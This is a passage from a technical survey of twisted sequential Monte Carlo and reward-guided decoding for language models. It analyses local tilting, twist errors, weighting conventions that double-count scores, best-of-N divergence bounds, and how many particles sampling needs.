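Using $(\psi^*_t)^c$ as the twist differs from sampling with a larger $\beta$. Raising a 0/1 potential to a power leaves it and the target unchanged, but $(\psi^*_t)^c$ still shifts weight towards prefixes that are more likely to pass. With other potentials, the optimal twist for $\phi^c$ is $\mathbb{E}[\phi^c \mid x_{1:t}]$, not $(\mathbb{E}[\phi \mid x_{1:t}])^c$. Suppose one prefix always leads to a potential of 2, and another leads to 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise to 1. Their optimal twists are 2 and 1.9. At $c=3$, the overconfident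 twist slightly favours the safe prefix, by 8 to 6.9. A tilt three times as strong would favour the risky one by 101 to 8, because cubing the potential before averaging gives the highest outcomes much more weight.

Greedy selection can therefore be bad even at finding high rewards. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the twist is perfect. The base model writes $T$ random bits, and the potential is the reward itself. A text that starts with 0 has a reward of 1 if its second half is all zeros, and 0 otherwise. A text that starts with 1 always has a reward of $2^{1-T/2}$. After the first bit, the expected reward is $2^{-T/2}$ if that bit is 0 and twice that if it is 1, so a greedy method starts with 1. For $T=32$, it gets a reward of about 0.00003. Under the tilted target, a third of texts start with 0, and all of those have a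 reward of 1, so the average reward is at least 1/3. Beam search also drops every text that starts with 0 unless it keeps tens of thousands of prefixes, because until half the text is written, every prefix that starts with 1 scores higher than every prefix that starts with 0. With an overconfident twist, the share of texts that start with 0 is $1/(1+2^c)$, or 3% at $c=5$.

### One particle: local tilting

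Large populations reduce the effect of these errors somewhat, because weak prefixes can survive until better evidence is available. A single particle that draws each token from the twist-guided proposal has no other particle to compare its weight with, so the weight has no effect and the method is local tilting. Zhu and Lu make this connection and list other names for the procedure, including action-level sampling, locally constrained decoding and value-based decoding.

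What does local tilting sample? Write the normaliser at step $t$ as

$$C_t(x_{1:t-1}) = \sum_{x'} p_0(x'\mid x_{1:t-1})\,\psi_t(x_{1:t-1},x').$$

The probability of a whole text under local tilting is then

$$q(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p_0(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})\,\psi_t(x_{1:t})}{C_t(x_{1:t-1})}.$$

If the last score is the true potential, rearranging gives the relation to the tilted target:

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{q(x)}{Z}\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{C_t(x_{1:t-1})}{\psi_{t-1}(x_{1:t-1})}.$$

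The factors in the product are the incremental weights that SMC would apply with this proposal. Local tilting drops these weights, so it samples the tilted target only if their product is the same for every text.

An experiment by Rohatgi and colleagues shows what can happen when local tilting drops the factors $C_t/\psi_{t-1}$. They asked a small language model for a one-sentence story without the letter "e" and blocked every token that contained one. This is local tilting with a twist of 1 for prefixes without an "e" and 0 for the rest. In one of the resulting stories, a character wants to buy two "hamburgars". After "hamburg", the base model presumably puts nearly all its probability on endings with an "e". Blocking those leaves a small remainder, which normalisation scales up to 100%. The factor $C_t/\psi_{t-1}$ is the size of this remainder. If it were 0.001, SMC would reduce the particle's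 weight a thousandfold and probably replace the particle with a copy of another one. Local tilting omits the factor, so it keeps the misspelled story.

Local normalisation can also push in the opposite direction from the whole-text tilt. In power sampling, the target is proportional to $p_0(x)^\alpha$, which makes likely texts even more likely. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) describes recent methods for this as forms of twisted SMC. Lowering the sampling temperature takes less compute, but it raises each next-token probability to the power $\alpha$ and normalises at every token. Suppose the first token is "a" with probability 0.6, followed by one of ten equally likely endings, or "b" with probability 0.4, followed by a single possible ending. For $\alpha=2$, temperature sampling picks "a" with probability $0.36/(0.36+0.16) = 0.69$. But each complete text that starts with "a" has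 a probability of only 0.06, so squaring the whole-text probabilities gives "a" a total of $10\times0.06^2 = 0.036$ against 0.16 for "b". Under the whole-text target, the first token is therefore "b" 82% of the time.

According to *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (2026), the two nearly agree only when the correction for the rest of the text varies little between the candidate tokens. In this example, the correction differs by a factor of ten.

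### Small errors in long texts

To show how even small errors accumulate, Rohatgi and colleagues use a base model that writes $T$ letters, each equally likely to be "a", "b" or "c", and a test that rejects any text with a "c". Under the tilted target, each letter is independently "a" or "b" with equal probability. The optimal twist is $(2/3)^{T-t}$ for a prefix of $t$ letters without a "c", and 0 for all others. The approximate twist is the same, except that it is too large by a factor of $1+e$ for prefixes ending in "a".

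Under local tilting, each letter is "a" with probability $(1+e)/(2+e)$. For $e=0.1$ this is 0.524, so the bias toward "a" would be hard to notice in any one letter.

| | 100 letters | 10,000 letters |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of "a"s, tilted target | 50 | 5,000 |
| Expected number of "a"s, local tilting | 52.4 | 5,238 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 50 |
| Total variation distance | 0.19 | 0.98 |

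The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The excess of "a"s grows in proportion to $T$ but the random variation only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so the excess eventually becomes larger than the variation, however small $e$ is. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance is at least a constant times $e\sqrt{T}$, until it levels off near 1.

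Local tilting multiplies the probability of each permitted text by $1.1$ for every "a" in it, up to a common constant. A text with 60 "a"s becomes $1.1^{20} \approx 6.7$ times as likely as one with 40, although the tilted target gives them equal probability.

Ratio weights cancel the error. When the base model proposes, the incremental weight of a permitted letter is

$$w_t \;\propto\; \frac{1.1^{[x_t = a]}}{1.1^{[x_{t-1}=a]}},$$

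where the brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. For the prefix "aab", the three factors are 1.1, 1 and $1/1.1$, and their product is 1. The first "a" earns an undeserved bonus of 10%, the second replaces it with its own, and the "b" removes it. At any point, only the last letter's bonus is still in the weight, and the true potential removes even that at the end. Local tilting pays the bonus for every "a" and never takes it back.

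The algorithm can also correct the twist-guided proposal if it keeps the weights, but it needs enough particles. Under the $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis, the number of samples needed to reweight whole texts from local tilting grows from one or two at 100 letters to about 85,000 at 10,000 letters. Resampling during generation avoids this growth, since the weights of two particles differ by at most 10% after a single step.

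Zhu and Lu prove an upper bound on the error of local tilting for a general twist. They measure the twist's quality by its Bellman error $\varepsilon$, the largest relative mismatch between the score of a prefix and the average score of its one-token extensions. The total variation distance from the target is at most $2T\varepsilon$, and therefore zero for a perfect twist. They conclude that local tilting is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is below about $1/(2T)$, but an upper bound can't establish that. In the three-letter example, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.05, so the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative beyond ten letters, while the actual distance at 100 letters is only 0.19.

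A trained network won't make exactly this error, so Rohatgi and colleagues also trained small networks as twists for the three-letter task. They compared local tilting with a method that can backtrack by deleting letters it has already written. Local tilting ended up further from the target, and the gap widened with length.

The evidence from a pretrained language model is weaker. The model wrote test cases for a Python function, and the error measured how far the lengths of the lists in them strayed from the target distribution. The error was 92 for local tilting and 70 for backtracking, with standard errors of about 7 and 8. The two methods matched the types of objects in the lists about equally well, and their outputs were about equally varied. Local tilting can also be a large improvement on no guidance. On a difficult bracket-matching prompt, it raised the share of correct completions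 from 3% to 58%.

### Scores that arrive late

A twist can also be accurate but one step late. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model generates random bits, and each 1 multiplies the final potential by $e \approx 2.718$. Under the tilted target, each bit is therefore 1 with probability $2.718/3.718 = 0.73$. The approximate twist is the optimal twist from the previous step, $\psi_t(x_{1:t}) = \psi^*_{t-1}(x_{1:t-1})$, and it is never wrong by more than a factor of two.

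This score doesn't depend on the bit being chosen, so local tilting chooses 0 and 1 with equal probability. The KL divergence from the target grows by 0.12 with every bit. This error removes the tilt, whereas the overconfident twist makes the output more tilted than intended.

With ratio weights, the information arrives one step late but still counts. The incremental weight is

$$\frac{\psi_t}{\psi_{t-1}} = \frac{\psi^*_{t-1}}{\psi^*_{t-2}},$$

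which is 2.718 times as large if the previous bit was a 1. Resampling then copies the particles that made the better choice one step earlier, and the last step accounts for the final bits. This works with a modest number of particles, because the delay is short and the particles' weights don't differ much in the meantime.

A longer task suggests how such delays arise in training. The base model writes bits in blocks of four, and the fourth bit of each block is 1 if the first three contain an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. A text passes if all these check bits are 0. The first three bits determine whether a block will pass, but to predict this after the third bit, the twist has to compute their parity, which is hard for neural networks to learn. After the fourth bit, the twist only has to read the check bit. Rohatgi and colleagues found that their networks learned the easy positions well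 before the hard ones.

During that stage of training, local tilting guesses the third bit. Half of the blocks fail, and by the time the score drops to zero, the guess can't be undone. A text of eight blocks passes with probability $1/2^8$, or 0.4%. Suppose instead that eight particles write the same text and the algorithm resamples after each check bit. Failed particles get a weight of zero, and copies of the successful ones replace them. A block stops the run only if all eight particles fail at once, which happens in 0.4% of blocks, so the whole run succeeds about 97% of the time. However, resampling also loses lineages, because about half of the particles leave no copies at each check.

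Resampling did the most harm with the A and B prefixes, but here it helps. The outcomes differ because of how the twist scores prefixes before the evidence arrives. An uninformative score leaves both good and bad prefixes in the population, so resampling on the next score can still select between them, whereas a confident wrong score may already have removed the good ones.

### Twists that are exact for another target

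Errors don't always grow with length. Rohatgi and colleagues call a twist consistent if it satisfies the same recursion as the optimal twist, so that every score equals the average score of its one-token extensions. A consistent twist is optimal for its own final potential $\psi_T$, even if $\psi_T$ differs from the intended potential $\phi$. All the factors $C_t/\psi_{t-1}$ then equal one, and local tilting samples exactly from the distribution proportional to $p_0\,\psi_T$. The only error is the difference between $\psi_T$ and $\phi$.

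Suppose the twist is always within a factor $\kappa$ of the optimal twist. Rohatgi and colleagues bound the total variation distance by $T\sqrt{2\log\kappa}$ for a general twist and by $\sqrt{2\log\kappa}$ for a consistent one. At $\kappa = 1.1$, the bound for a consistent twist is 0.44. It doesn't grow with the length of the text because a consistent twist's errors must carry through to the score of the finished text, which can also be off by at most 10%.

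In the three-letter example, the original twist is inconsistent because it adds 10% whenever the current prefix ends in "a", and the bonus disappears if a "b" follows. A consistent twist could instead add the 10% only to finished texts that end in "a". Before the last letter, its scores would be 5% too high for every permitted prefix, which doesn't affect the choice between them. Only the last letter would be biased, and the expected number of "a"s in 10,000 letters would be 5,000.02.

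A twist can be consistent and still have the wrong strength. For example, a twist that is exact for ten times the intended $\beta$ is consistent, and local tilting will sample from that much stronger tilt. The error can be hard to detect in SMC too, because with the twist-guided proposal all the weights stay equal and the ESS stays at $N$ until the true potential enters at the last step.

One way to get a consistent twist is to train a second language model $\pi$ and use the ratio $\psi_t = \pi(x_{1:t})/p_0(x_{1:t})$. This ratio satisfies the recursion because the next-token probabilities under $\pi$ sum to one. Local tilting with this twist is the same as sampling from $\pi$. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains earlier findings that such implicit scores guide individual tokens better than networks trained to predict the final potential directly, because that training does not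 enforce consistency.

Combining several such ratios generally breaks consistency. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) uses models trained by reinforcement learning on different rewards to predict what training on a new reward would produce. It multiplies powers of the models' ratios to the base model and normalises at each token. As the paper notes, this generally differs from normalising over whole texts, though the two are similar if the normalisers don't depend on the text written so far. For new rewards that combine the old ones, the method still recovered most of the reward gained by actual training, often with errors comparable to the difference between two training runs. Dropping the weights may therefore do little harm when the scores come from well-trained models. However, a method can match the average reward from actual training while giving individual texts quite different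 probabilities from the tilted target.

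## When does scoring every step push harder than the intended tilt?

The errors described in the last section disappear with unlimited particles because each weight divides the new score by the old one. Some reward-guided decoders skip this division and apply the full score every time they resample. As particles are added, these decoders converge to a different distribution, usually one tilted more strongly than the intended target.

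### Three conventions and their targets

Let $G_t(x_{1:t})$ be the weight that an algorithm uses when it resamples at step $t$. Suppose again that the base model proposes, the algorithm resamples at every step, and the number of particles is unlimited. Each step multiplies a prefix's share of the population by the probability of the next token and by $G_t$, so the finished texts follow

$$\pi(x) \propto p_0(x)\prod_{t=1}^{T} G_t(x_{1:t}).$$

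Statisticians call this the Feynman–Kac form. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses it for diffusion models and treats a reward on the finished output as the special case where every factor except the last equals one. More generally, the algorithm samples the tilted target whenever the factors multiply to $\phi(x)$. Three common choices of weight give three different products:

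| Convention | Weight at step $t$ | Distribution of finished texts |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of successive scores | $\psi_t/\psi_{t-1}$ | $p_0\,\phi$ |
| Absolute score, applied afresh | $\psi_t$ | $p_0\,\phi\,\psi_1\psi_2\cdots\psi_{T-1}$ |
| Product of step scores | $g_t$ | $p_0\,g_1g_2\cdots g_T$ |

In the first two rows, the true potential replaces $\psi_T$ at the last step. In the third, $g_t$ rates step $t$ alone.

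The last two conventions both multiply in one factor per step, but $\psi_t$ rates the whole prefix. A promising first line therefore raises $\psi_1$, $\psi_2$ and every later score, and the absolute convention counts it each time, whereas step scores count it once, in $g_1$. The absolute convention also makes the target depend on how often the algorithm resamples, because an absolute score that triggers no resampling is overwritten by the next one. Step scores accumulate in the weight until the next resampling event, so the schedule doesn't affect their target.

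The ratio convention needs little bookkeeping. In *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026), a method for generating images, each particle stores the score that the last resampling event applied. Its copies inherit this number, and the next event subtracts it from the new score before exponentiating. The method also adjusts $\beta$ during generation, but the cancellation still works because the stored score is already multiplied by the old $\beta$.

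### Counting one judgement ten times

Suppose the base model is equally likely to write two prefixes. Every text that starts with the first earns a reward of 0.9, and every text that starts with the second earns 0.6. The reward model gives these same scores at every step. At $\beta = 1$, the exact twist is $e^{0.9}$ for the first prefix and $e^{0.6}$ for the second, so the intended odds of the first over the second are $e^{0.3} \approx 1.35$.

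| Odds in favor of the first prefix | 1 event | 5 events | 10 events | Share of output after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 57% |
| Absolute | 1.35 | 4.5 | 20 | 95% |
| Product, with $g_t$ = 0.9 or 0.6 | 1.5 | 7.6 | 58 | 98% |

Under the ratio convention, the first event applies the whole tilt and the next nine weights all equal one. Under the absolute convention, each event multiplies the odds by another 1.35, so ten events multiply them by $e^3 \approx 20$. The developer asked for $\beta = 1$ but got the equivalent of $\beta = 10$, even though the reward model has no error and there is no sampling noise in this example.

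Dividing $\beta$ by the number of events fully corrects the absolute convention only if each text's score stays the same throughout. If scores change, the convention also distorts the choice between texts with the same final reward. Suppose one text scores 0.9 at all ten events and another scores 0.5 at the first nine and 0.9 at the last. The tilted target gives them equal odds if the base model does, but the absolute convention favors the first by $e^{9\times0.4} \approx 37$. With $\beta$ divided by ten, the first text is still favored by a factor of 1.4, so a solution that starts with low scores remains at a disadvantage even if it ends just as well.

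### When a product is the right target

The product in the last row of the table can be exactly what a developer wants. If $g_t$ is the probability that step $t$ is sound, given that the earlier steps are, then

$$g_1g_2\cdots g_T = P(\text{every step is sound}).$$

Weighting the base model by this product conditions it on every step being sound, which is a sensible goal for a proof. Ten steps that are each sound with probability 0.9 are all sound 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% for ten steps at 0.6, so favoring the first by 58 to 1 is correct.

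This defence holds only if each score adds new information. Suppose the second prefix scores 0.6 because of one doubtful assumption in its first line, and every later step follows correctly. The first factor should then be 0.6 and the other nine 1. A reward model that reads the whole prefix may keep returning 0.6 because the assumption is still in it, and the product then counts the same doubt ten times.

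A score that estimates the chance of a correct final answer is a twist. Multiplying successive estimates is not justified, because they all estimate the probability of the same event. Two successive 60% forecasts of the same event do not imply a 36% chance that it will happen.

### What published systems do

Puri and colleagues present their method as sampling from the texts in which the reward model accepts every step. Their stated target is the base model times the product of the acceptance probabilities, which is the product convention. But at every step, their printed algorithm scores each prefix, applies a softmax (which makes the weights proportional to the exponential of the score) and resamples. It doesn't divide by the previous score, so it follows the absolute convention. Xu, one of Puri's co-authors, describes the same softmax resampling at each step in *Particle filtering for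 better LLM reasoning*.

How hard the algorithm pushes depends on how it combines the step scores into one number per prefix. Puri and colleagues list four options: the product of the scores so far, which is their default, the minimum, the latest score, or a single score for the whole partial solution. If one prefix scores 0.9 at every step and another scores 0.6, the last three options all favor the first by 20 to 1 after ten steps. The default favors it by 79 to 1, because it exponentiates the running product and so counts the early steps again at every later step. The stated target would favor it by 58 to 1. The paper's theorem that accuracy estimates are unbiased is about this target, so it doesn't apply to an algorithm that uses the softmax weights.

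Of the options, using the latest score comes closest to a legitimate product. If the score covers only the newest step, each step's score counts once, and the target is the base model times $\exp(\sum_t s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the score of step $t$.

As printed, the algorithm also keeps scoring and resampling all particles until the last one stops. If one solution ends at step 10 and the last ends at step 20, the algorithm applies the first solution's final score again at each step from 11 to 20. This may favor short solutions that score well.

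*Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also writes the target as a product of step likelihoods and resamples on a softmax of the current score. It describes the score both as an estimate of the probability of acceptance and as an unnormalised log-likelihood. If the score is a log-likelihood, the softmax weights match the stated target, and the intended odds are 20. If it is a probability, the target implies odds of 58. However, to check whether the reward model is overconfident, the paper compares its scores for partial solutions with how often the full responses are correct. That check treats the score as a forecast of the final result, and for a forecast the right weight is the ratio.

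The modified method multiplies the score by a factor that is smaller when the effective sample size (ESS) is low, which flattens the weights early in a solution. This reduces the repeated counting but doesn't remove it, because later weights never divide out the scores already applied.

Ahmadi and colleagues use two weighting conventions. In their internally guided runs, the weight accumulates the decoder's own probabilities for the tokens it commits to, which is the product convention. Since the decoder also drew the tokens with those probabilities, the target roughly squares them, much like power sampling with $\alpha = 2$. In their externally guided runs, a process reward model scores every step of the prefix, and the average score $p$ gives a weight of $p/(1-p)$, which replaces the old weight at each block boundary. They call this the "absolute" form, say that it does not have the same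 kind of target as their accumulated weights, and treat these runs as a robustness check.

The scale of the weights matters as much as the convention. Ahmadi and colleagues attribute their log-odds scale to Puri and colleagues, but the algorithm Puri and colleagues printed takes a softmax of the score itself. For scores of 0.9 and 0.6, a softmax of the probabilities gives odds of 1.35 at each event, whereas a softmax of the log-odds gives $9/1.5 = 6$. Xu reports a case in which the reward model gave 0.9453 to the first step of a wrong solution and 0.5156 to the first step of a correct one. This favors the wrong solution by a factor of 1.5 with probabilities and 16 with log-odds. If the scores at the next step no longer favor the wrong solution, the ratio convention removes this factor, while the absolute convention leaves it in the target.

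A rule that resamples only when the ESS is low can limit the repetition. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that if the largest weight is at most $\eta$ times the smallest, then

$$\mathrm{ESS} \ge \frac{4\eta}{(\eta+1)^2}\,N.$$

A softmax of scores between 0 and 1 has $\eta \le e$, so the ESS never falls below $0.79N$ and a threshold of $N/2$ never triggers resampling. Giannone and colleagues switch on their correction when the ESS drops to $N/2$, so their scores probably had a wider range. With weights of 9 and 1.5, $\eta$ is 6 and the lowest possible ESS is $0.49N$, which occurs when one particle in seven has the better prefix. Resampling then raises that prefix to half the population. The ESS at the next boundary is $0.66N$, so the algorithm doesn't resample again and the score counts only once. Real scores differ more and keep changing, so a run may well resample several times, but the threshold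 prevents the automatic repetition in Puri and colleagues' algorithm.

Overwriting the weights also makes the strength of the tilt depend on the resampling scheme. Ahmadi and colleagues compare ordinary multinomial resampling with Chopthin, which makes fewer copies of heavy particles and gives those copies larger weights to compensate. Both schemes preserve the target if the algorithm carries the weights forward, but the externally guided runs discard them at the next boundary. Suppose one of 16 particles has ten times the weight of each of the others. Multinomial resampling gives it an average of 6.4 copies, ten times as many as each of the others. With the paper's settings, Chopthin gives it about 3.0 copies, 3.4 times as many as each of the others. Once the compensating weights are discarded, that resampling step favors the heavy particle by a factor of 3.4 instead of 10. Switching schemes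 under external guidance therefore changes both the strength of the tilt and the number of surviving lineages.

### The limit of very sharp weights

If one particle holds 99% of the weight, there is an 85% chance that all 16 draws in a multinomial resampling event copy it. With weight even more concentrated on one particle, this happens at every event. Each block of text then starts with $N$ copies of the same prefix, the base model writes $N$ continuations, and the best one replaces all the others. This is blockwise best-of-$N$, a greedy search that never returns to an earlier choice.

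The ratio convention doesn't prevent this. When all the particles are copies of one prefix, they have the same previous score, and dividing by it leaves their order unchanged. With sharp enough weights, 16 particles therefore behave the same way under either convention.

How far does this move the output from the base model? Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, study the simpler method that draws $N$ whole texts and returns the one with the highest reward. They prove that

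$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{best-of-}N \,\|\, p_0) \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

Earlier papers treated the right-hand side as the exact value. For $N=16$, it equals 1.84 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms.

Divergence adds up over blocks, as it does over tokens. Blockwise best-of-$N$ makes one selection per block, so with $N=16$ and 20 blocks the bound on the divergence is $20\times1.84\approx36.7$ nats, compared with 1.84 for a single choice among 16 whole texts. By the $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ rule, approximating a distribution 36.7 nats from the base model by reweighting the base model's samples would take about $10^{16}$ texts.

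Both figures are upper bounds, but they are not equally tight. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a probability above $\delta$, the true value is at most $2N(N-1)\delta$ below the bound. Any particular long text is extremely unlikely, so 1.84 is nearly exact for whole texts, as long as no two have the same reward. A block, though, may have only a few plausible continuations. With two equally likely continuations, the divergence can't exceed $\log 2 = 0.69$ however large $N$ is, and 20 such blocks add up to at most 13.9 nats. A block that the base model writes almost deterministically adds almost nothing.

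*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports bounds of this kind for a method that chooses among candidate blocks of 16 tokens. With 2, 4, 8 and 16 candidates, the bounds are 2.9, 9.4, 18.1 and 27.7 nats. Each is about 15 times the bound for a single selection, as expected for responses of about 15 blocks. The reward on the worst-served objective also rose with each increase in the number of candidates, from 0.68 to 1.27.

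A large divergence can therefore bring a large reward. Beirami and colleagues note that blockwise selection with a tenth as many candidates generally reaches a similar trade-off between reward and divergence to whole-text best-of-$N$. This saves computation for someone who wants high reward, but blockwise selection is a problem for someone who set $\beta$ small to stay close to the base model. In this limit the size of the score gaps no longer matters, and a block that scores 0.01 higher than its rivals is chosen as surely as one that scores 0.5 higher.

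### Returning the best particle

The choice of final output can add another push toward high scores. Many systems return the finished particle with the highest score instead of drawing one by weight. Puri and colleagues rank the finished solutions with an outcome reward model, and Giannone and colleagues use the same reward model that guided the search. The method in *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* is designed to avoid counting scores twice, but it also returns the image with the highest reward.

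In the earlier example with correct ratio weights, texts that start with the first prefix make up 57% of the target. Suppose a run ends with 16 independent samples from that target. Picking one at random returns a text with the first prefix 57% of the time. Picking the one with the highest reward returns a text with the second prefix only if all 16 samples start with it, which happens about once in 860,000 runs. In this example, picking the highest reward at the end favors the first prefix far more than ten rounds of double counting do.

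The best-of-$N$ bound applies to this step too, with $\sigma$ in place of $p_0$, so choosing the best of 16 independent samples moves the output up to 1.84 nats away from the tilted target. Adding particles widens this gap, because a random draw approaches $\sigma$ as $N$ grows, while the highest-scoring particle approaches the text with the highest reward, whatever $\beta$ was. If the particles share most of their text, the final choice has less effect because it can only pick between endings. A method that preserves more lineages therefore also increases the effect of the final choice.

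Puri and colleagues acknowledge that returning the highest-weight particle or taking a weighted majority vote would better reflect the typical texts under their target. They chose the highest-scoring answer to make the comparison with earlier work fair. That choice is reasonable for a mathematics problem with a single correct answer, and it makes the SMC run a way to find good candidates.

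## How many particles are enough?

Adding particles reduces the harm from a wrong twist, but small examples give no general rule for how many a task needs. Zhu and Lu (February 2026) and Golowich and colleagues (March 2026) derive formulas for text generation. Both papers measure error as the total variation distance between the output and the tilted target. An error of 0.1 means that the probability of any set of texts differs from its target by at most 10 percentage points.

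This measure applies to one text drawn at the end of each run, so lineage loss alone does not raise it. Enough particles by this measure can therefore be too few for someone who wants several different answers from one run.

### A sufficient number

The bound of Golowich and colleagues uses two quantities. Action-level coverage, $C$, is the largest factor by which the tilted target can favor a next step over the base model:

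$$C = \max \frac{\sigma(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})}{p_0(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})} = \max \frac{\psi^*_{t+1}(x_{1:t+1})}{\psi^*_t(x_{1:t})}.$$

If a prefix has a 30% chance of passing a test and one next token raises this to 60%, the ratio for that token is 2. If the base model gives 0.1% of its probability to the continuations that can still pass, the ratio is about 1,000, and most particles will fail at that step. Coverage depends on the base model and the target, but not on the twist.

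The other quantity measures the twist's error at step $t$. Under the optimal twist, each prefix has a share of the population proportional to $p_0\,\psi^*_t$. Under the actual twist, its share is proportional to $p_0\,\psi_t$. The chi-square error compares the two:

$$\chi^2_t = \sum_{\text{prefixes}} \frac{(\text{correct share})^2}{\text{share under the twist}} - 1.$$

The chi-square error is zero when the shares agree. In the earlier example with prefixes A and B, the correct shares were 1/3 and 2/3, but the twist gave 0.9 and 0.1, so the error is 3.6. Nearly all of it comes from B, which the twist underrates. A twist that gave 0.1 to A and 0.9 to B would have an error of only 0.6, because underrating a prefix adds more error when its correct share is larger.

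If the base model proposes and the algorithm resamples at every step with ratio weights, the total variation distance is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{N}}\left(T + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\sqrt{\chi^2_t}\right).$$

With $T = 100$ steps, a coverage of 2 and a perfect twist, the bound is $100\sqrt{2/N}$, which equals 0.1 at $N = 2{,}000{,}000$ particles. If the chi-square error is instead 1 at every step before the last, a bound of 0.1 requires about eight million particles. With 32 particles and a perfect twist, the bound is 25, which is uninformative because the distance can't exceed 1.

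The theorem guarantees that two million particles are enough for every task with this length and coverage, even the least favorable, so a particular task may need far fewer.

As the A and B example showed, the raw totals are correct on average over many runs, and the error arises because each run divides by its own total. Golowich and colleagues prove that the total variation distance is therefore at most $\mathbb{E}|\hat Z - Z|/(2Z)$, where $\hat Z$ is the run's estimate of $Z$. Treating the exact second score in the A and B example as the final one gives a bound of 0.27, and B's average share was off by 0.23.

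Each step adds noise to $\hat Z$. Like the noise in any average, it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. It is larger when the valuable next steps are rare under the base model, which $C$ accounts for, and when the population is concentrated on the wrong prefixes, which $\chi^2_t$ accounts for. The proof adds up the noise from all $T$ steps, so the sufficient number of particles quadruples if the text becomes twice as long or if the permitted error is halved.

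Longer steps don't necessarily reduce the number of particles needed. Merging ten tokens into one step reduces $T$ from 100 to 10, but the ratios of the ten tokens multiply. If each ratio can be as high as 2, the coverage of the merged step is 1,024 and the sufficient number of particles rises to ten million. Such runs of favorable tokens may be impossible in a given task, since for a 0/1 test the ratios along any whole text multiply to at most $1/Z$. If the whole text is a single step, the formula gives $100/Z$ particles for an error of 0.1, which is the number needed when sampling whole texts and discarding the failures.

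Rare mistakes can inflate the chi-square error out of proportion to their effect. Suppose the twist is perfect except at one step, where it reduces a kind of prefix with a correct share of 0.1% to a billionth of that share. The chi-square error at that step is about a million, and the sufficient number rises from 2 million to about 240 million. Yet losing these prefixes entirely would change the output by only 0.1 percentage points. Golowich and colleagues therefore give another bound, in which $M$ is any number of at least 1:

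$$T\sqrt{\frac{MC}{N}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} P_\sigma(\text{the twist underrates the prefix at step } t \text{ by a factor of } M \text{ or more}).$$

With $M = 1.1$, about 2.2 million particles guarantee an error of 0.101 in this example. Adding particles does not remove the extra 0.001, which remains unless $M$ is raised enough to include the neglected prefixes.

Higher accuracy takes much less computation if the twist is within a factor $\kappa$ of the optimal twist for every prefix. The algorithm can then accept each run's output with a probability proportional to $\hat Z$, up to a cap, and start again if it rejects. In the A and B example, it would more often reject the runs that lost B, because their estimates of $Z$ are low, which restores B's share to exactly 2/3 if no estimate exceeds the cap. For an error of $\delta$, this method needs on the order of $T\kappa^4C^2\log(\kappa T/\delta)$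 particles and $\kappa^2\log(1/\delta)$ runs. Each further digit of accuracy adds a fixed number of particles and runs, whereas under the bound for a single run it multiplies the number of particles by 100.

### Particles that interfere with each other

Golowich and colleagues give an example that partly answers how much of the two million figure is due to looseness in the proof. In their example, SMC has a perfect twist but still needs more particles as the text gets longer. The base model writes random bits, and each 1 doubles the final potential, so each bit is 1 with probability 2/3 under the tilted target.

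With two particles, there are three possible outcomes at each step. Both draw a 1 with probability 1/4, and all the weight is then on 1s. With probability 1/2 they draw one of each, and the 1 gets 2/3 of the weight. Both draw a 0 with probability 1/4, and no weight is on 1s. The average share of the 1s is

$$\tfrac14\cdot 1 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23 + \tfrac14\cdot 0 = 0.583,$$

which is less than 2/3. The particles interfere because the algorithm normalises their weights together. A 1 is worth twice as much as a 0, but it can only take weight from a 0, so this advantage is wasted when the other particle has also drawn a 1.

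The output is a series of independent bits, each with this slightly low chance of being 1. The deficit shrinks as $N$ grows, approximately as $0.15/N$, but it affects every bit. The table gives the resulting distances, calculated with a normal approximation for the number of 1s.

| Particles | Chance of a 1 | Distance at 100 steps | Distance at 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
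| 8 | 0.647 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| 32 | 0.662 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| 128 | 0.666 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 13 particles at 100 steps and 125 at 10,000. The general bound requires more than a million even at 100 steps. The number needed in this example grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$, so no fixed number of particles is enough for texts of every length, even with a perfect twist. But on an easy task like this one, the number that the general bound guarantees is sufficient can far exceed the number needed.

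A twist-guided proposal would solve this example exactly with one particle, but it requires the average score of all possible next steps. SMC with rejection sampling, which Golowich and colleagues introduce, avoids that calculation. It fills the new population one place at a time:

1. Pick a particle at random from the current population and let the base model extend it by one step.
2. Accept the extended prefix with probability $\psi_t(x_{1:t})/(\eta\,\psi_{t-1}(x_{1:t-1}))$, where $\eta$ is at least the largest possible ratio of successive scores.
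3. After a rejection, return to the first step and pick a particle again. Stop when the new population has $N$ members.

In the example with bits, the algorithm accepts a 1 twice as often as a 0, so two-thirds of the accepted bits are 1s, whatever the other particles have drawn. Good prefixes still get more descendants because the algorithm accepts their extensions more often.

This removes the first term from the bound, which becomes

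$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{\chi^2_t}.$$

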